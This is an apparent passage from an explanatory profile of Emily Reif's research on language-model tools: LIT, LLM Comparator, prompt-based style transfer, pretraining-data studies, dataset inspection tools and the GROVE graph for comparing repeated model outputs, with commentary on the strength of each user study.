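These are demonstrations by LIT's own developers, who reported no user study. At first, LIT could handle only about 10,000 examples at once. According to PAIR's *Releases* page, a later version raised the limit to 100,000 and was renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool because it could also work with images and tables. Further updates added support for models such as Gemini and Llama, and a display of which parts of a prompt influenced the generated text.

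LIT is still available, but it is unclear how much work continues on it. Its latest release in April 2026 was version 1.3.1. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page described it in March 2026 as "under active development by a small team", but Tenney and colleagues had already used the same words in 2020. In August 2026, a copy of PAIR's code page did not mark LIT as archived.

Reif is listed tenth of the paper's eleven authors. The names after Tenney and Wexler, who contributed equally, are in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't show how much she contributed.

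### LLM Comparator

A long chatbot answer usually has no correct label, unlike a film review, so developers who have changed a model often compare its answers with those of an older version. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many teams use a third language model as a judge. For each prompt, the judge rates which answer is better and writes a short reason. The team averages several ratings because they vary from one run to the next.

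Developers may learn that their new model wins 56% of the time, but not what to fix. Many of them read the answers one by one in a spreadsheet. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows the prompts, answers, ratings and reasons in a table next to a set of charts.

The charts divide the results in three ways. The first shows scores by type of prompt, such as coding or e-mail writing. The second groups the judge's reasons into themes. One language model condenses the reasons into short points, and another proposes themes, such as "is more concise". The program then uses embeddings to match points to themes and counts how often the judge cited each theme in favor of each model. The third shows differences in the answers themselves, including phrases that one model uses far more than the other and any feature the user defines, such as length or bulleted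 lists.

Kahng and colleagues watched six people at Google use the tool on their own recent evaluations, in sessions of about 45 minutes. One noticed that the new model answered a coding prompt with code alone, while the older model also explained the code. This participant found more cases among the coding prompts, then saw that the theme "Provide clear explanations" strongly favored the older model. Another searched for phrases like "I'm sorry" to find refusals, and later found that the theme "Avoids harmful content" brought up the same phrases without a search. A third started from a type of prompt with an unusually high win rate and found answers that were far too short.

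Participants were cautious about the judge's ratings. One read many examples because the judge was sometimes wrong, and another hid the scores and tried to predict them. This caution was sensible because the themes summarize what the judge wrote, and the reason a language model gives for a rating may not be what determined it. Kahng and colleagues also warned that the grouping could contain errors, partly because embeddings reflect the form of a sentence as well as its meaning.

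The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people reached better conclusions with the tool than with a spreadsheet. The tool was popular inside Google, with more than 400 users in its first three months. PAIR has since archived the public code, according to the August 2026 copy of its code page. Archiving normally means that development has stopped. Researchers still cite the work. For example, *Token Signatures of Code* (2026), which compares how language models write code, cites both the original paper and a journal version from 2024. Reif was the sixth of ten authors on the original paper.

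### Explaining models to a wider public

Reif has also worked on material for readers who don't build models. The 2021 *Distill* article *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* explains the parts of a graph neural network and the reasons for each design choice. Like a language model, a graph neural network represents each item with an embedding. It updates each embedding with information from linked items, so in a molecule, an atom's embedding comes to reflect the atoms around it.

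Her Google Research profile also lists an interactive article about Patchscopes, a method that has a language model describe its own internal states in words. A researcher takes the numbers the model computed for a word in one text and inserts them into a second run that prompts the model to describe them. The model's answer is easier to read than a probe's score, but it is generated text and may be wrong. The profile lists no co-authors, so Reif's contribution to the article is unclear.

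Reif's profile mentions the Waterfall of Meaning but does not describe it, and it does not appear in her list of publications.

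## Text data and the variety of generated text

Most of Reif's tools work with models that have already been trained. Since 2021 she has also worked on the text that goes into language models and the text they generate. She began with a method for getting a model to rewrite a sentence in almost any style a user asks for.

### Rewriting and story writing

Style transfer is the task of rewriting text in a different style while keeping its meaning. Most earlier programs had to learn from a large set of labeled examples, and even the most flexible ones needed several sentences in the target style. They could therefore handle only styles for which someone had prepared examples, such as formal or positive.

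A user can ask a language model for a rewrite without giving examples, which is known as zero-shot prompting. But a model trained to continue text may not carry out the request. If asked for a more positive version of "that is an ugly dress", it might compliment the user's writing instead. Including examples of the same kind of rewrite in the prompt helps, but someone has to write new examples for every style.

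In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) prompted a model to rewrite a sentence by giving it examples of other rewrites. Their prompt opens with a fixed set of sentences, each followed by a different instruction and a rewritten version. The user's sentence and instruction come last, in the same format. The model continues the pattern, so it can follow an instruction such as "make this melodramatic" even if none of the examples is melodramatic. The team called this method augmented zero-shot learning. Reif and Daphne Ippolito contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at a conference in 2022.

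For the main test, the team chose six unusual instructions, including "more comic" and "include the word balloon". LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, rewrote 50 sentences from Reddit stories in each style. In one rewrite, an old man in a brown coat became a man with "the light of life faded from his sunken eyes". Three professional raters judged each rewrite for style, meaning and fluency, and scored the model's versions almost as highly as those the researchers had written. The model failed to give a valid answer 25.4% of the time without the examples and 0.6% of the time with them.

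The team also tested the method on a standard task, changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews. According to an automatic classifier, 90.6% of the rewrites had the right sentiment, compared with 59.1% without examples and 94.3% with five examples of the exact task. But the rewrites shared little wording with human rewrites of the same reviews. They scored 10.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap, while the best specially trained system scored 55.2. The team attributes this to the model's tendency to add information. In the main test, its rewrites averaged 107 characters, up from 66 in the originals. Invented details may be welcome in a story, but they make the method risky when a rewrite must stay faithful to the source.

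In one control, the team had the model simply paraphrase each sentence. Raters unexpectedly scored these paraphrases highly for "more formal" and "more melodramatic", although the team had asked for neither. Because the model tended toward those styles anyway, its success with them is weaker evidence of the prompt's effect than its success with the others. Reif and colleagues suggested studying which styles language models produce by default, and Reif's 2026 tool GROVE makes such tendencies visible.

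Thirty members of a creative writing group tried the method in a story editor and made 333 rewrite requests, including one for a passage "to be less diabolical". The editor was probably a version of Wordcraft. *Wordcraft* (Coenen, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes an editor that can also continue a story, fill a gap or elaborate on a phrase. It ran on Meena, a Google model trained for conversation, which sometimes talked about the story instead of writing it. Asked to fill a blank with four words, it once replied, "Why does he need the four words?" Adding a few examples to the prompt made such replies less common. In a 2022 follow-up, Yuan, Coenen and colleagues had people write short stories with and without Wordcraft and found that its suggestions could help writers who were stuck. Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues then commissioned stories from 13 professional writers for *Creative Writing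 with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), which Reif did not co-author.

Filling gaps in a text remained hard for prompted models, and much smaller models trained for the task tended to do it better. Ippolito, Dugan and colleagues (2022), including Reif, found that a single model could both fill gaps and continue a text if its original training had included filling gaps, but not if it had been trained only to continue text.

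### What training data does to a model

A language model's behavior depends partly on its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers decide how recent that text should be, what to filter out and which sources to include. They often rely on intuition, because testing a choice properly means training a new model from scratch.

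Shayne Longpre, Gregory Yauney, Reif and eight colleagues pretrained 28 language models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Each had 1.5 billion parameters, and the team varied the age of the data, the filters and the mix of sources.

Models did worse when their training text and the test material came from different periods. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on more specific examples, reduced this effect but did not remove it, so a developer can't fully update an old model by fine-tuning it on new text.

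Filtering text involved a trade-off between good results on standard benchmarks and a low risk of toxic output. Developers may also have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that recognizes it better, presumably because a model learns to recognize such text by seeing it. The team could not predict a filter's effect from the characteristics of the text. Varied sources, such as books and web pages, helped, and the team recommended giving them higher priority.

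Because the team trained every model itself, its results are stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models, which differ in many ways besides their data. But the models were small. PaLM, the Google model whose report Reif had co-written a year earlier, had 360 times as many parameters, and the effects could be larger or smaller at that scale.

If the age of the data matters because old text is unlike new text, the similarity between a model's pretraining data and a task's text might predict how well the model will do on that task. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this common assumption in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They compared two large pretraining collections, the Pile and C4, with the text of many benchmarks, using similarity measures based on words, embeddings or a language model.

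For multilingual datasets, greater similarity was associated with better performance. For the other benchmarks, similarity was not correlated with accuracy, and the measures were not correlated with one another, so none of them may capture the kind of similarity that matters. The study is good evidence against using these measures to predict performance, but weaker evidence that similarity is unimportant.

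The two studies don't contradict each other. The first changed the training data and measured the effect on performance. The second looked for a pattern across benchmarks, whose differences in difficulty could hide a real effect of the data.

### Inspecting large text collections

For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Models*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) identified who prepares data for language models at Google by examining the responsibilities of teams that contribute to the models. They then interviewed ten of these "dataset practitioners". The practitioners considered data quality a top priority but agreed little on what it was or how to measure it. To judge it, they relied on intuition or wrote their own code for each dataset. Ten people at one company can't represent the whole industry, though their lack of agreement is more striking because they shared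 an employer.

Two tools that Reif built with Minsuk Kahng and others make parts of this work easier. The first, LinguisticLens, is for datasets written by a language model. Developers often make these by giving a model a few examples and asking for more, and the results can be repetitive in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a model might write the reviews "The soup was cold, but the service was warm" and "The plot was thin, but the acting was strong". They have different topics and share few important words, but their sentence structure is the same. A dataset with thousands of such sentences would be much less varied than its topics suggest.

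Reif, Kahng and Petridis (2023) introduced LinguisticLens in *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models*. The tool can group texts by grammar as well as by wording or meaning. Grouping by grammar would put the two reviews together. The groups form a hierarchy, so a user can scan the whole dataset and then open a group to read its texts.

The second tool, AutoHistograms, replaces some of the code that practitioners write for each dataset. Measures such as toxicity are useful for many datasets, but others depend on the subject. A practitioner may want to count instruments and genres in text about music, or diseases and symptoms in medical text. AutoHistograms uses a language model to find such categories and draws histograms, which are bar charts of how often each item appears. The user can also ask for a new category.

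In a study reported in *Automatic Histograms* (Reif, Qian and colleagues, 2024), ten data practitioners learned the tool quickly and used it to find things they could act on. That shows it is usable, but a chart can still be wrong if the language model misses an item or miscategorizes it. A practitioner would need to check some of the underlying texts before relying on the counts.

### Why one answer misleads

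LinguisticLens helps users find repetition across a dataset. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when someone sends one prompt many times. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program usually picks a word partly at random. Each answer is therefore one draw from an output distribution, which is the set of answers the model may give and how likely each one is.

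In the best-known example, many language models asked to invent a character choose the name "Elara Voss" or another Elara surprisingly often. Before 2023, "Elara Voss" did not appear in public records or published text. A user who reads one story about Elara has no reason to find the name odd, and the pattern becomes visible only after several more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a similar case in which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told exactly the same joke about coffee. They attribute this repetition to alignment, the later training that makes a model more helpful and safer, and suggest asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities.

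*Beyond One Output*, the GROVE paper, cites earlier research which found that people adjusting a prompt often stopped after one good answer or gave up on a promising prompt after one bad one. It also cites other work which found that people trusted the model too much when they saw only one answer.

To learn how experts deal with this, Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers, ten of them doctoral students, who used language models for open-ended tasks. Most judged a prompt by reading many answers in a notebook or a text file. One recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT to find rare answers.

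Whether variety was good depended on the task. Uniform output was a serious problem for at least five of the researchers, who used models to generate data. One was building a group of simulated scientific experts and saw no point in having several if they all gave the same advice. Others were building systems for the public and wanted consistency, though they didn't need identical wording.

They also had no agreed way to measure variety. One researcher asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido. She wasn't sure whether to call those stories similar. About 61% of the group often started with automatic measures, but several found that these missed what mattered in their projects.

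### How GROVE works

GROVE draws many answers as one graph. According to the paper's acknowledgments, an Amazon AI PhD Fellowship supports Reif, so she is almost certainly a doctoral student at Washington. The latest revision of the paper does not name a conference or journal.

The team first tried simpler displays. One was the word tree, which Wattenberg and Viégas introduced in 2008. It shows where sentences with the same beginning split, but not where they come back together, as answers from a language model often do. Another highlighted shared phrases in color, but people still had to read every answer.

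To build the graph, GROVE splits each answer into words and links them in order, so that each answer starts as a separate chain. It then compares words from different answers and merges those that are similar enough. For most words, the score is

score = cos(a, b) − |i − j| / 20

where a and b are the embeddings of the two words, and i and j are their positions in their answers. The first term is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The second lowers the score of words that are far apart. If "botanist" is the fifth word of one answer and the ninth of another, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the two merge. If it is the fifth word of one and the seventeenth of the other, the score is only 0.4, and they stay separate. For very common words such as "the", GROVE compares the neighboring words instead. It also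 rejects any merge that would create a loop.

Merging the words that answers share can let a reader trace a sentence the model never wrote. For example, if "Elara was a botanist from Peru" and "Thomas was a botanist from London" share their middle words in the graph, a reader could trace "Elara was a botanist from London". To prevent this, GROVE draws each answer as its own continuous line through the graph. Words that occur in more answers are larger and tend to sit near the center.

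When the team asked for short biographies of made-up historical figures, the graph showed at a glance that most were named Elara and most sentences had the same structure. Clicking "botanist" would fade every biography without that word. Users can also read the original answers in a list or add a second prompt, shown in another color. The team also compared generated one-sentence summaries of the Obama, Trump and Taft presidencies. Those for Obama and Trump began with the same phrase, "presidency was marked by", while those for Taft varied more.

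How varied the answers look in GROVE depends partly on the user's settings. A lower threshold merges more words, which makes the same answers look more uniform. GROVE also shows only a sample of the possible answers, so a rare one may be missing even from a few hundred.

### What the user studies found

Reif and colleagues ran three online studies that compared the graph with a plain list of the same answers. Participants acted as game designers writing prompts for fantasy monsters and places, and each used both displays.

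In the first study, participants saw two sets of responses to the same prompt and had to say which was more varied. The correct answer was the set generated at the higher temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In the second, they answered questions about 20 responses to one prompt, such as which name was most common. In the third, they compared 20 responses from each of two hidden prompts, and for some questions had to decide which prompt had produced a given sentence.

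| Task | Participants (included in comparison) | More accurate display | Time with the graph | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which set is more varied | 47 (36) | Graph, by 12 points | 10.9 seconds less per question | Strongly for the graph |
| Understand one set | 44 (26) | List, by 5.7 points | About 1 minute more | Split between strong views |
| Find differences between two sets | 40 (40) | List, by 10 points | 58 seconds more | Spread across the scale |

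All three differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but none of the differences in time was. The time saved in the first study narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052, against 0.05), so it is safer to treat it as a possible advantage of the graph, though the paper counts it as an actual one.

The first result fits the graph's purpose, though the test may have favored the graph. Temperature changes the choice of words, and the graph shows where words differ. The graph might help less with the Joe and Fido stories, where the question is whether different plots count as real variety. A temperature difference of only 0.1 is also an imperfect guide to which set is more varied, because variety depends on the prompt too.

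The second result is the least certain. The team left out 18 of the 44 participants because they had not completed the task with both displays, some because they ran out of time. If slower participants had more trouble with one display than the other, leaving them out could have changed the result. The third study had no such losses and found a larger advantage for the list, especially on questions about names, phrases and percentages. But people can read 20 answers one by one fairly easily. The list might lose much of its advantage with 200 answers, which the studies did not test.

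In all three studies, participants said the graph was better for understanding the range of answers, even though they were more accurate with the list in two of the studies. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests were mostly about details rather than range. Still, a display can give people a sense of understanding without helping them answer specific questions.

About 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the graph and the list. GROVE already combines them, but the studies tested each separately, so it is unknown how well people would do with the full tool. The team also used online participants, not the researchers it had interviewed, and has yet to test GROVE in those researchers' everyday work.

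GROVE's graph works best for short answers with similar structures, such as several translations of the same poem. It also shows clearly when a model keeps making the same choice. One model kept answering Zeus when asked to name a Greek god or goddess, and only the phrasing changed at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The graph works poorly for long and varied answers. For "tell me a story about Seattle", the lines were so tangled that the graph showed only that the stories differed. Collecting more answers can make this worse, because GROVE draws every one.

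*Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts particular choices from each answer and shows how they are distributed across repeated samples. Because the tool summarizes these choices instead of drawing each answer as a path, it may work better for long texts, but it can't show how a whole sentence branches.
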